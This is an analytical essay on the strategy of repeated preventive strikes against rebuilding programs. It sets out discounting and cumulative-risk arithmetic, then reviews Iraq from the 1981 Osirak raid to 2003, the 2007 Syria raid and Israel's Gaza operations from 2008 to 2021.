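# Repeated preventive strikes against technology programs that rebuild

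## What a policy of repeated strikes is, and the arithmetic behind it

A policy of repeated preventive strikes is an attempt to keep a rival below a dangerous level of capability by attacking its program, letting it rebuild, and attacking again. The target may be a nuclear program, a rocket arsenal or, in some recent proposals, a rival's work on artificial intelligence (AI), which could be rebuilt at a very different pace. The practice is usually called "mowing the grass", a metaphor from Israel's campaigns in Gaza. Gibilisco's *Mowing the grass* (2023) describes a cycle in which a government attacks to destroy a group's capacity and gets a period of quiet while the group recovers.

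The attacker is the state that strikes, and the target is the state or group whose program it hits. The strike threshold is the level of recovered capability at which the attacker strikes again. The delay is the time between a strike and the program's return to that threshold. An attacker has a standing strike policy if it has a settled intention to strike every time the program returns to the threshold. Because the definition depends on intention, a government that bombs a factory one year and bombs its replacement a decade later, after a fresh debate, has carried out two strikes but may never have had a standing strike policy.

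### Sooner rather than later

A preventive strike aims to stop a rival from gaining a capability in the future, even though the rival is not about to attack. A preemptive strike is launched because the attacker believes the rival is about to attack. In *Striking First* (2006), a RAND study for the US Air Force, Karl Mueller and four colleagues distinguish the two by motive. They say a state preempts to gain the advantage of striking first, while it attacks preventively to fight sooner rather than later, usually because the military balance is shifting against it. Their model case of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt at the start of the Six-Day War in 1967. Their examples of prevention are Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq and the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003.

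Politicians blur the distinction between preemption and prevention, as the US National Security Strategy of 2002 did when it used "preemption" for attacks on threats that were far from imminent. The distinction matters legally because, according to RAND, international law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defense but usually does not accept a preventive one. Gray (2007), in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, thinks the United Nations Charter leaves enough room to make anticipatory self-defense "legal, or legal enough", and he admits that on this reading the law hardly restrains anyone. Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, would base the distinction on how certain the coming wrong is instead of how near it is. That would make little difference to a standing strike policy, since the threat from a half-rebuilt program is usually neither certain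 nor imminent.

Preventive strikes can include cyberattacks and sabotage as well as airstrikes and other open force, according to Mueller in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. The action must aim to weaken an adversary before a possible conflict and go beyond normal peaceful competition.

A preventive attacker fears a power shift, a change in relative strength that would let the rival demand more later, even if the rival never overtakes the attacker. Levy, in *Preventive War*, a 2011 survey of the subject, notes that a limited shift is most likely to provoke an attack when it carries the rival across an important military threshold, with the nuclear threshold the clearest example. Speed also matters, because a fast shift leaves the declining state less time to arm, find allies or reach an accommodation.

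War harms both sides, so some bargain should leave both better off than fighting. The standard explanation for why they may still fail to reach one is that a rising state cannot bind itself not to exploit its future strength, which is known as the commitment problem.

Suppose a baker in a town without courts is thinking of training an apprentice, who would work for low wages for five years and promises never to open a shop across the street. Both would gain if the apprentice kept the promise. But in five years the apprentice will have the skill and good reason to open the shop, and nobody will be able to prevent it. Both know this now, so the baker refuses to teach, and both end up poorer even though neither has lied or misunderstood anything. A declining state is in the baker's position, but instead of refusing to teach, it attacks while it still can.

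### A war that settles the matter

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) turned this into a model. Two states divide something of value in each period, indefinitely. The rising state would have some probability of winning a war in the first period, and a higher one from the second period on. The most it can offer its rival in the first period is all of that period's prize. It cannot credibly promise a share of later prizes, because by then it will be strong enough to take that share back. If the declining state's coming loss of power is large enough relative to the losses from war, even the whole first-period prize is too little, and the declining state attacks. It does so because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, and it need not expect an invasion.

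Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that the same mechanism drives several kinds of war, and his condition for the preventive kind fits on one line. Let Δ be the rise in the rival's chance of winning and L the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys. If the states are patient, the declining one prefers to fight when

Δ(1 − L) > L

If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, any shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

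War is final in both models. Fearon lets the winner settle the issue its own way in every later period, and Powell treats war as a costly lottery that eliminates one state or the other. This assumption describes conquest fairly well and keeps the mathematics manageable, but it also makes preventive war look like a single heavy loss followed by permanent relief.

### When a strike only resets the clock

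A raid on a reactor leaves the target with its government, most of its engineers and, as a rule, its motive, so it starts to rebuild. Because the strike only postpones the power shift, the commitment problem returns. The target still cannot convincingly promise to stay weak, and the attacker faces the same choice when the program gets back to the threshold. Levy, writing about a single strike, concluded that where an adversary can rebuild within a few years, the benefits "may be too temporary to be worth the risk". A policy of repeated strikes is a partial answer to this objection, since the attacker tries to renew the temporary benefit by striking again.

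Whether the reply is any good depends partly on the target's choices. Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* summarizes an argument by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that large, rapid power shifts almost always come from a decision to build new military capabilities, and seldom from uneven economic growth. Such projects take years to produce results. If a stronger state can see the whole investment, it can strike before the weapons are ready, and the weaker state, knowing this, never begins. On their account, preventive war requires uncertainty about what the other side is building.

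That reasoning ought to apply to rebuilding as well. A target that expects a strike at the threshold, and has no way to hide, is wasting its money. So when a target does rebuild after a strike, some part of this reasoning has failed. The target may think it can hide the new work, or doubt that the attacker will return. The attacker would gain by removing that doubt. Fearon remarks that if a declining state could commit itself to fight later instead of giving in to bigger demands, its bargaining power would not fall, and it would have no need to attack now. One can read a standing strike policy as an attempt to make that kind of commitment believable by acting on it repeatedly.

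Gray would object to a policy of repeated strikes, because he holds that preventive war can be an occasional option but not a doctrine. He considers it always a gamble, in which the attacker loses the advantage of the initiative unless success comes quickly. Yet he also advises that preventive action should be a raid, not an invasion and occupation. That advice is in tension with his rejection of a doctrine, because a raid leaves the target able to rebuild, and somebody then has to decide what to do once it has. Gray adds that after a preventive war against a distant threat, nobody can know whether the war was necessary, and under a standing policy that doubt would recur with every strike.

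In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. They judge preventive war over such AI unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. Because a monopoly has no natural end date, a state that used force to keep one against rivals able to rebuild would have to plan to keep striking indefinitely.

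### The bill for striking for ever

The arithmetic of such a budget is ordinary discounting. All the numbers are illustrative, and none is an estimate for a real program.

Let each strike cost c. That covers aircraft and munitions, but also retaliation and diplomatic damage, and the political part can be the larger one. RAND gives the example of October 1973, when Israel decided against striking Egypt first because the political costs outweighed even considerable military advantages. Let each strike gain a delay of d years. Let the attacker discount the future at a yearly rate r, so that a cost t years away counts today for only e^(−rt) of its size. An attacker that strikes now and every d years for ever then faces a total, in present value, of

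c + c·e^(−rd) + c·e^(−2rd) + … = c / (1 − e^(−rd))

With c at $10 billion and r at 5%, the bill is about $105 billion if each strike buys a two-year delay and about $405 billion if the delay is six months. The bill is approximately c/(rd) plus half of c, so halving the delay nearly doubles it.

Present value of striking for ever at $10 billion a strike, in billions of dollars:

| Delay after each strike | r = 2% | r = 5% | r = 10% |
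|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 105 | 45 | 25 |
| 2 years | 255 | 105 | 55 |
| 6 months | 1,005 | 405 | 205 |

The discount rate matters most when the alternative to repeated strikes is one big war. Powell analyzed a similar choice, in which a state compares the yearly cost of deterring a rival indefinitely with the cost of a single war to remove it. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union, if it had to continue indefinitely, "would either drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. Repeated strikes are also a recurring cost. Suppose a war costing $150 billion would end a program for good. For a government that discounts at 2% and would otherwise strike every two years, the strikes have a present value of $255 billion, so the war is cheaper. At 5%, the strikes come to $105 billion and the war is more expensive.

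Politicians may discount the future steeply. Levy suggests that elected leaders in particular have short time horizons, since they face the political consequences of a war fought now but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors. He offers this as a reason why democracies might be reluctant to fight preventive wars. Short horizons have the opposite effect on a policy of repeated strikes, because the leader who starts it answers for one strike or perhaps two and leaves the rest to later governments. Levy also cites evidence that people discount future losses less than future gains, which would make the fear of decline weigh more heavily than a simple discount rate implies.

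None of this settles whether the delay is worth having. Without discounting, the strikes cost c/d a year, so the policy pays only if a year of delay is worth more than that. The break-even value is $5 billion for a two-year delay and $20 billion for a six-month one. Discounting at 5% raises these values only to about $5.25 billion and $20.25 billion, because it reduces the present value of future benefits as well as future costs. The discount rate can therefore determine the choice between strikes and a war, but it has little effect on the choice between strikes and doing nothing.

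The attacker has some control over d through the strike threshold. With a high threshold, it waits longer between strikes and spends less per year, but a late or mistaken intelligence report may leave it no time to act. A low threshold gives more warning, but the attacker must strike more often, at activity that is further from being dangerous and may even be innocent.

### Delays that shrink and risks that add up

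The formula for the bill rests on an assumption that flatters the attacker, namely that the tenth strike works as well as the first. Targets learn. They can spread their equipment out, dig deeper or store spare parts. Suppose each strike gains only a fraction q of the delay that the previous one gained. The total time gained is then

d + dq + dq² + … = d / (1 − q)

With a first delay of two years and q at 0.7, the total delay can't exceed 6.7 years, however many times the attacker strikes. The first five strikes cause delays of 2 years, 1.4 years, a little under a year, about eight months, and less than six months. If each strike costs $10 billion, a year of delay costs $5 billion in the first round and almost $21 billion in the fifth. An attacker that values a year of delay at $20 billion should stop after four strikes, having gained about five years for $40 billion.

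If the target runs short of money, or its specialists emigrate, each strike may instead set it back further than the last. In that case q is above 1 and the total delay has no cap. The usual metaphor of mowing the grass implies that q equals 1, since grass grows back at much the same rate each time.

Each round of strikes also carries some chance p of disaster. The target may retaliate and the exchange may grow into full war, a danger that Levy notes even for limited strikes. Or the attacker may miss a hidden part of the program, which the target then completes unseen. If p is the same each time and the rounds are independent, the chance of getting through n rounds without disaster is (1 − p)^n. For p = 10% and n = 7, that is 48%. A government that judges each round separately and finds a 10% risk tolerable could therefore end up accepting a 52% risk over seven rounds.

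The cumulative risk is much higher when each strike delays the program only briefly. Holding a program down for ten years takes five strikes if they come every two years and twenty if they come every six months. If each strike carries a 10% risk, the chance of getting through the decade safely is 59% with five strikes and 12% with twenty.

Real rounds are not independent. An attacker that has mapped a program once may find it more easily the next time, while a target that has been bombed has more reason to hide. Gray argues that preventive action needs intelligence that is good enough, not perfect, and that demanding perfection would rule out ever acting. This seems right for a single strike, but the same standard can be far too low for a policy that has to meet it every year or two indefinitely.

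### The quantities that decide a case

In practice, the result of these sums depends on the length of the delay, the cost per round, the chance of missing the program, and how the attacker uses the time gained.

The delay each strike causes affects the rest of the calculation because it determines how many rounds of strikes are needed. It is hard to know beforehand because it depends on what the target has stored elsewhere, what its people remember how to do, and how badly it wants the program back.

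The cost of each round of strikes should include the cost of a larger war, multiplied by the probability that the round starts one. A 5% chance of a $400 billion war adds $20 billion to the expected cost of each round. If the sorties cost $10 billion, an estimate that counts only them leaves out two-thirds of the total.

The chance of missing the program is harder to include in the cost, because a bad enough miss ends the policy. The target then has the capability the strikes were meant to deny it, and the attacker may not find out for some time.

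Levy lists new allies, more arms and a stronger economy as things that reduce a declining state's need for prevention. All of them take years, so a delay is worth paying for if the attacker uses it to pursue them. A delay can also be valuable if the rival's advantage is likely to pass by itself. Britain expected this of Germany in the mid-1930s, and Levy considers that mistaken expectation the critical reason for appeasement. An attacker that does nothing with its two years of quiet has spent $10 billion and still faces the same problem.

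## Iraq, 1981 to 2003: from one raid to a decade of strikes

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s took less than two minutes to destroy Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian died. The raid was the third attack on the project in just over two years. Israeli agents had damaged the reactor's cores in a factory near Toulouse in April 1979, and Iranian aircraft had bombed the site in September 1980, early in the Iran-Iraq War, but did little damage.

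After the raid, Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said his country would not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction to use against it. *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) traces the "Begin doctrine" to this statement. Begin also vowed to strike as often as necessary, which would have made the doctrine a standing policy. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Operation Opera*, answered that the risks would rise with each strike. Neither the vow nor the warning was tested in Iraq. Israel did not bomb the country's nuclear program again, although the program soon grew much larger than the one Israel had hit.

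### A reactor under supervision

In 1975 Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice president, declared that buying the reactor was the first real step toward an Arab atomic bomb. Iraq had wanted a different type, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year, but France would not sell it. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) collects estimates of how much plutonium a year the reactor France did sell could have produced. The CIA expected about 1 kilogram, Iraq's own scientists about 2, the French about 4 and the Israelis about 8. Even the most advanced bomb design needs some 5 kilograms, so Iraq would have needed five years to make enough for one bomb by the CIA's estimate and less than eight months by Israel's.

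These estimates assume that nobody would have interfered. But French technicians worked at the reactor and filed daily reports, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks civilian nuclear sites, were due to visit as often as every two weeks. Making plutonium for a single bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of radioactive rods and far more fuel than research required. France supplied the fuel and could have stopped. Reiter concludes that Iraq probably could not have produced a bomb's worth of plutonium before France cut off the fuel.

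Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, thought the inspections would fail because Iraq could shut inspectors out on a pretext, as it had for several months in 1980 after the Iranian bombing. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed on site throughout, and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. This is a fair answer for 1980 but less reassuring over a longer period, because Iraq had agreed to French inspection only until 1989, and the argument depends on France continuing to put nonproliferation ahead of a profitable contract.

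### The program that came next

Iraq hoped to rebuild the Osirak reactor, and Saudi Arabia offered to help pay, but France eventually declined. By then Saddam had turned to a secret program. In September 1981 he brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading nuclear physicist who had been imprisoned since 1979 and who went on to run the program. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the loss of Osirak while Iraq built elsewhere. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their facilities. According to figures Reiter cites, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it.

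The new program relied on enriched uranium, which has a higher share of the isotope needed for a bomb than natural uranium. Iraq tried several enrichment methods and invested most in two, one using large electromagnets and the other fast-spinning centrifuges.

Iraq's response to the raid looks slower in the chronology in *Nuclear*, published in 2004 by the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion. The group found that the enrichment office opened in January 1982 with no more than several hundred staff, and that Iraq began building a large electromagnetic plant only in late 1987, near the end of its war with Iran. German engineers brought centrifuge designs to Baghdad in August 1988. Iraq formally decided that year to build nuclear weapons and wanted the first by the summer of 1991, by its own account as recorded in the Institute for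 Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*. When war ended the program in early 1991, it had several thousand staff, one centrifuge running on a test stand, and a few micrograms of enriched uranium from the electromagnets.

Iraq spent about six years on fairly modest research, then three rushing to expand the program. The raid may explain why Iraq worked in secret and focused on uranium. It explains the program's size by 1990 less well, because most of the construction came long after the raid.

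### Did the raid gain time?

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. That would take the delay to 1996, so his figure includes five years in which a coalition bombed Iraq and inspectors then worked there. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, made the more careful claim that the raid only set Iraq back, but by just enough to keep it from having a bomb in the 1991 Gulf War, after which it never got another chance to build one.

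Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's defense of the raid the best argued. Tamsett argues that the loss of Osirak pushed Iraq from plutonium to uranium enrichment, where it never solved its supply and engineering problems. Reiter objects that Tamsett assumed the reactor could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times even Israel's estimate. He also thinks Tamsett underrates the enrichment work. Jafar estimated in 1990 that the centrifuges would be ready by 1993 or 1994. By 1991, Iraqi engineers had also not solved several bomb design problems that they would have faced with either material. On Reiter's account, Iraq would probably have had no bomb in 1991 even without the raid.

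*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on several new Iraqi sources, finds that the raid set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Even so, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief from the same year, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (Belfer Center), adds that Iraq had intended to use Osirak to gain know-how, not to produce plutonium for bombs.

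The two critics disagree about what the raid interrupted. Reiter reports that Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon, which would mean that a weapons program existed by the time of the raid. But his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist. David Albright, Hamza's former co-author, came to believe that Hamza exaggerated. Braut-Hegghammer's account seems safer to rely on. According to the summary in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, the program was drifting in 1981, and political support for a weapons option was "inconsistent at best".

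Pollack's argument is the hardest to dismiss, because Iraq did fight the Gulf War without a bomb. But the delay was long enough only because Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990, before his centrifuges were ready, and Israel could not have planned on that timing. Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995. If Saddam had waited five years, the raid might now be remembered for giving him his bomb program.

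### The 1991 war and the inspectors

The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait bombed nearly all of Iraq's key nuclear facilities and largely destroyed both electromagnetic enrichment plants. It did not bomb the centrifuge program's research site at Rashdiya, which it had never found, or Al Furat, where Iraq planned to build and run centrifuges. A Pentagon spokesman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991) that planners had mistaken one surviving site for a general industrial plant. *Operation Desert Storm Air Campaign*, a review by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found that intelligence agencies had missed some of Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical facilities.

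Inspectors from the IAEA and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, then searched for what the bombing had missed. Iraq at first concealed the enrichment program, moving documents and burying equipment. It admitted the program existed only after the IAEA seized some of the electromagnetic components in the summer of 1991. Later that year it dug up large quantities of equipment and handed them over for destruction. In 1992 the IAEA demolished Al Athir, the planned site for assembling weapons, which bombing had damaged but not destroyed. Iraq made its fullest disclosure after Husayn Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the program's former chief, defected in August 1995. It then gave inspectors a large collection of nuclear documents and equipment.

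Strikes continued alongside the inspections. In January 1993 the US Navy fired cruise missiles at Zaafaraniyah, a plant that had made enrichment equipment, to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors. Fuhrmann credits the strike with significantly curtailing the electromagnetic enrichment program. But the Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam had ended the nuclear program in 1991, so there may have been little left to curtail.

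American and British aircraft also patrolled no-fly zones in the north and south that together covered more than 62% of the country (Conversino 2005, *Operation DESERT FOX*). The patrols were meant to contain Saddam and did not directly target weapons programs, but they kept strike aircraft nearby and gave planners years of detailed knowledge of Iraq's air defenses. The full cost of repeatedly striking Iraq would include a share of the cost of those patrols, because any one operation looked cheap only with the bases and intelligence already in place.

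### Four days in December 1998

*Operation Desert Fox* (Brom, 1999) describes how Saddam stepped up his efforts from October 1997 to get rid of both UNSCOM and the UN's economic sanctions. On December 15, 1998, UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was not cooperating, and he pulled out his inspectors. The United States and Britain started bombing the next day and stopped on December 19. They flew more than 600 sorties, fired 415 cruise missiles and struck 97 facilities. Only 11 of these were weapons industry and production sites. Most of the others belonged to the air defenses, the command network and the forces that protected Saddam.

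US officials were pleased with the results. Defense Secretary William Cohen said the strikes had set the missile program back by at least a year, and General Anthony Zinni, who commanded the operation, later raised the estimate to between one and two years. The CIA's *Iraq* (1999), a secret joint report with military intelligence, was more cautious. It dates from that February, and the government declassified it in March 2026. It counted 16 damaged sites with links to weapons of mass destruction, including nine that worked on liquid-fuel missiles. The analysts agreed that repairs could take one to two years, but they expected the missile program to return to its earlier level within a year because Iraq could move the work to other buildings and use spare machinery.

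In the same report, analysts concluded that the inspectors' departure gave Iraq about 18 hours' warning, and that Iraq had probably moved much of the critical equipment before the bombs fell. Some items, including two wind tunnels, were too large to move. This finding undercuts Conversino's 2005 claim that the speed of the attack had denied Iraq the time to disperse its equipment. Iraq may have resumed test flights of an unmanned aircraft by early February, and analysts thought it could repair the main building at one suspected chemical weapons plant within a month. They expected the strikes to have almost no effect on nuclear work, since they knew of no Iraqi facility that was doing any.

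The Carnegie Endowment (1999) reported that officials in Washington suggested the United States could contain Saddam by launching missiles whenever intelligence detected a revival of his weapons programs. In *Once Should be Enough, Says Desert Fox Commander*, Kozaryn (1998) reported that Zinni likewise told journalists US forces would stand ready to act again. These statements outlined a standing strike policy, but the strikes depended on detecting a revival, and the people best placed to detect one had just left. The Carnegie Endowment also objected that more strikes would do little good if the administration treated Iraq's weapons production sites as off limits.

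After Desert Fox, the United States and Britain had no other major clash with Iraq until they invaded in 2003, although Iraq's missile work revived well before then. During the bombing, Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, predicted that the attackers could not keep it up for more than a few days. He was right, which is consistent with a later argument that the operation emboldened Saddam.

### What survived until 2003

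In *Regime Strategic Intent* and the findings published with it, the Iraq Survey Group set out what had become of each program.

| Program | What happened after the 1991 war | What remained in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Saddam ended it in 1991, and skills decayed | Scientists in other jobs, plus some hidden documents and parts |
| Chemical | Iraq secretly destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991 | Probable ability to make mustard gas in quantity within three to six months |
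| Biological | Iraq gave it up in 1995, and its main plant was demolished in 1996 | Know-how for an elementary program within weeks or months |
| Missiles | Iraq lost its long-range force but could keep ranges up to 150 km | New missiles in service and designs for ranges of 400 to 1,000 km |

Bombing mainly damaged large buildings that the attackers already knew about. It doesn't explain the end of the biological program. Iraq greatly expanded its main biological plant, Al Hakam, between 1992 and 1994, after the heaviest bombing of the period, and kept it until it was destroyed under UN supervision in 1996. Inspectors also finished destroying much of the electromagnetic equipment and forced Iraq to admit to centrifuge work that the bombers had not found.

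Sanctions changed Saddam's priorities. After 1991 he mainly wanted them lifted, and the Survey Group judged that starting any banned program would have put that at risk. It also listed fear of attack as one possible reason Iraq did not resume making chemical munitions. The threat of further strikes may therefore have contributed to Iraq's restraint, but the evidence does not show how much.

The years after 1998 come closest to a test of bombing without inspection. Iraq had just been bombed, the inspectors were gone, and the missile programs accelerated. The test is imperfect because Iraq also had much more money. The UN's Oil-for-Food program, which let Iraq sell oil under supervision from late 1996, had rescued the economy, and Saddam's government diverted part of the proceeds. Three of Iraq's four weapons programs had stopped before Desert Fox in December 1998, and the fourth, missiles,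 sped up afterwards. These dates count against the view, found in the history blog Musings on Iraq (2012) and elsewhere, that Desert Fox finished off the programs.

The loss of the inspectors also left the attackers unsure what weapons programs Iraq still had. In 2002 US intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program and could have a device by the end of the decade. Conversino describes assessments of Iraq's weapons as frozen in time, partly because the inspections had ended. An attacker with a standing strike policy would have been bombing Iraq to stop a nuclear program that no longer existed.

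### Other attacks, and the raid on Syria

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps looked beyond Iraq to every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that the prospect of retaliation and international condemnation did little to deter attacks. States were more likely to attack when they believed that the other side might use nuclear weapons or otherwise turn aggressive.

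The same two scholars also examined whether attacks work, using 16 cases from 1942 to 2007. Peacetime raids delayed the target's program, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because they often missed or because the attacker didn't know where the important sites were. The raids that succeeded came long before any threat was imminent, which is also when international law gives them the least support. Reiter was more negative in a separate monograph, concluding that preventive attacks generally fail to delay the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Even the modest delay from peacetime raids may overstate how well attacks work, since governments tend to attack the programs they think they can hurt.

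Some of the wartime cases were campaigns of repeated strikes. British commandos failed to destroy the Norsk Hydro heavy water plant in occupied Norway in 1942. In November 1943, Allied bombers set production back by a few months, and in 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry Germany was using to move the heavy water out. Germany had no other source of heavy water, so the Allies could keep returning to the same place.

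Syria's program is the clearest case of one that did not come back. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Israel's prime minister had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it, but Bush refused because he feared the reaction to an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. Few leaders condemned the Israeli raid. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more, and has not visibly rebuilt.

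### Why Iraq rebuilt once and not twice

Braut-Hegghammer suggests in a policy brief that the outcome of a strike depends on how advanced the target is. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may decide that starting again costs too much, and may find no foreign supplier willing to help. A state that has mastered the whole process of making nuclear material, as Iran had, can rebuild faster and has influential people with a stake in rebuilding. For states between these two, either outcome is possible. Braut-Hegghammer doubts that repeated strikes offer a lasting solution and recommends political engagement.

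Syria fits this scheme, but Iraq in 1981 fits it badly. Fuhrmann notes that both countries depended on one crucial facility when Israel attacked, and that neither was about to build a bomb. Yet Iraq went on to build a far larger program. It had oil revenue and a research center that had operated a Soviet reactor since 1968, and it could still buy from abroad, including centrifuge technology from West Germany. It also benefited because many outsiders assumed the raid had ended its nuclear ambitions. Syria relied on North Korea, came under IAEA investigation after it was attacked, and was fighting a civil war from 2011. Any of these could explain why Syria did not rebuild, so its case is weak evidence that bombing alone was enough.

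Comparing Iraq after 1981 with Iraq after 1991 is more informative, because Saddam ruled throughout and never gave up his interest in nuclear weapons. Iraq rebuilt its program after 1981 but not after 1991. A lack of expertise does not explain the difference, since the program had perhaps 400 scientists in 1981 and thousands of people with years of experience in enrichment in 1991. The government also kept its nuclear scientists from leaving the country after 1991 and found them related work to preserve their skills. But foreign inspectors could now enter Iraq's laboratories, and the UN controlled its imports and most of its oil income.

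Both handicaps were less severe for the missile program. The UN allowed Iraq to develop short-range missiles, so its engineers stayed in practice and its factories stayed open. After Desert Fox, the program still had the people and machinery to continue.

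## Gaza and the naming of the doctrine, 2007 to 2023

American officials spoke in 1998 of bombing Iraq whenever its weapons programs revived, but they never followed through. Israel came closer to such a policy in Gaza, where it carried out four large operations against Hamas in under thirteen years. Hamas, an Islamist movement that wants to replace Israel with a Palestinian state, seized the territory in June 2007 and began to build up rockets, tunnels and ground forces. By then the Israeli army had concluded from the Palestinian uprising of 2000 to 2005 that it could not defeat Hamas decisively. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *A Classical Analysis of the 2014 Israel-Hamas Conflict*, the army thought it could achieve satisfactory security only for an unspecified time.

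### The case for a limited aim

Efraim Inbar and Eitan Shamir, two Israeli political scientists, gave this practice its best-known defense in *Mowing the Grass*, published online in 2013 and in print in 2014. They argue that Israel cannot negotiate an end to the conflict because Hamas rejects any diplomatic settlement and accepts ceasefires only as pauses. In their view, Hamas is also too well rooted in Palestinian society for an army to remove. They therefore limit the aim of force to wearing down Hamas's capabilities.

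On their account, Israel first tolerates a good deal of provocation, then acts on a large scale, mainly to destroy weapons and the means of making and using them. They hope a heavy blow will also deter the enemy, but they expect that effect to be temporary and do not base their case on it.

The BESA Center's *Mowing the Grass in Gaza* applied the argument to the 2014 fighting, stating that "buying time is a legitimate goal". It said that Israel could gain more time by destroying things that were hard and expensive to replace, and that Hamas's isolation that year would slow its rebuilding further. It advised against overthrowing Hamas because it predicted that Israeli rule, a more radical group or chaos would follow.

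Inbar and Shamir limited their argument to armed groups and held that Iran needed separate treatment. They also warned that the strategy might fail against groups that became more like states. Hamas already resembled a state in some respects. It governed a territory, and an unnamed Israeli commander quoted in the Daily Journal later said it had about 30,000 fighters, including 400 naval commandos.

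Operation Defensive Shield, one of the four cases in their article, fits the metaphor poorly. In that 2002 operation, Israel reoccupied Palestinian cities in the West Bank, and its forces have kept entering them since. That constant access served some of the same purposes as inspections in Iraq. Israel had no such access in Gaza after it withdrew in 2005.

### Four operations

The table gives the time from the end of each operation to the start of the next large round of fighting. The death tolls are rounded from counts by the United Nations and B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights group.

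| Operation | Palestinians killed | Killed on the Israeli side | Time to the next large round | Arsenal in Gaza by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cast Lead, December 2008 to January 2009 | 1,400 | 13 | 3 years 10 months | More smuggled rockets, some able to reach Tel Aviv |
| Pillar of Defense, November 2012 | 170 | 6 | 1 year 7 months | About 6,000 rockets, dozens able to reach Haifa |
| Protective Edge, July to August 2014 | 2,250 | 73 | 6 years 8 months | Between 14,000 and 23,000 rockets, many of them home-made |
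| Guardian of the Walls, May 2021 | 260 | 13 | 2 years 4 months | Thousands of rockets and a force trained for ground assault |

These intervals do not shrink steadily, as they would if Hamas had recovered faster each time. The two longest followed the two operations in which Israeli ground troops entered Gaza. Four cases are too few to show that the troops caused the longer intervals, and a change in Egyptian policy may explain the longest. Hamas had received its longer-range rockets through Sudan and tunnels under the Egyptian border, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Hamas amassed thousands of rockets to strike at Israel* (2021). After the Egyptian army overthrew President Mohamed Morsi, an ally of Hamas, in 2013, Egypt cracked down on the smuggling and Hamas had to develop its own rocket industry.

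The intervals also overstate the delay, because Hamas rebuilt its arsenal well before it fought again. Daoud, in *Hamas Rocket Arsenal Restored to Pre-Protective Edge Numbers*, reported an Israeli estimate that Hamas had as many rockets as just before the 2014 war, though most were short-range and of lower quality. The arsenal kept growing. The commander quoted in the Daily Journal put it at 7,000 rockets, with a similar number held by a smaller group, Islamic Jihad. JINSA's *NatSec Brief* (2021), from a Washington think tank, gave a much higher figure of about 23,000 for the two groups before the 2021 operation and 11,750 after it. By JINSA's figures, the groups fired 4,428 rockets in eleven days, so almost two-fifths of the reduction came from rockets they fired rather than rockets Israel destroyed.

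The 6,000 figure for July 2014 comes from the Combating Terrorism Center's *The Combat Performance of Hamas in the Gaza War of 2014*. The rockets' range and rate of fire grew too. One rocket landed that month in Hadera, nearly 70 miles from Gaza, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hamas unveils bigger, better rocket arsenal against Israel*. Militants fired 470 rockets in the first 24 hours of the 2021 round, compared with daily peaks of 312 in 2012 and 192 in 2014, according to a researcher cited in *Gaza's Rockets*.

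Israel's defenses improved over the same years, mainly through Iron Dome, a system that shoots down incoming rockets. The Conversation's *Gaza's enhanced rocket technology challenges Israel's defences* estimates that one Israeli died for every 204 rockets in 2008, every 270 in 2012 and every 1,429 in 2014. In the first four days of the 2021 fighting, the figure was back to one for every 206, so Hamas had caught up with a very expensive defense, at least for those days.

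Hamas's infantry also improved. It fled from Israeli troops in the winter of 2008 to 2009, but in 2014 it fought to defend its tunnels, and 45 Israelis died in the search for them, according to the Middle East Forum's *Rethinking Operation Protective Edge*.

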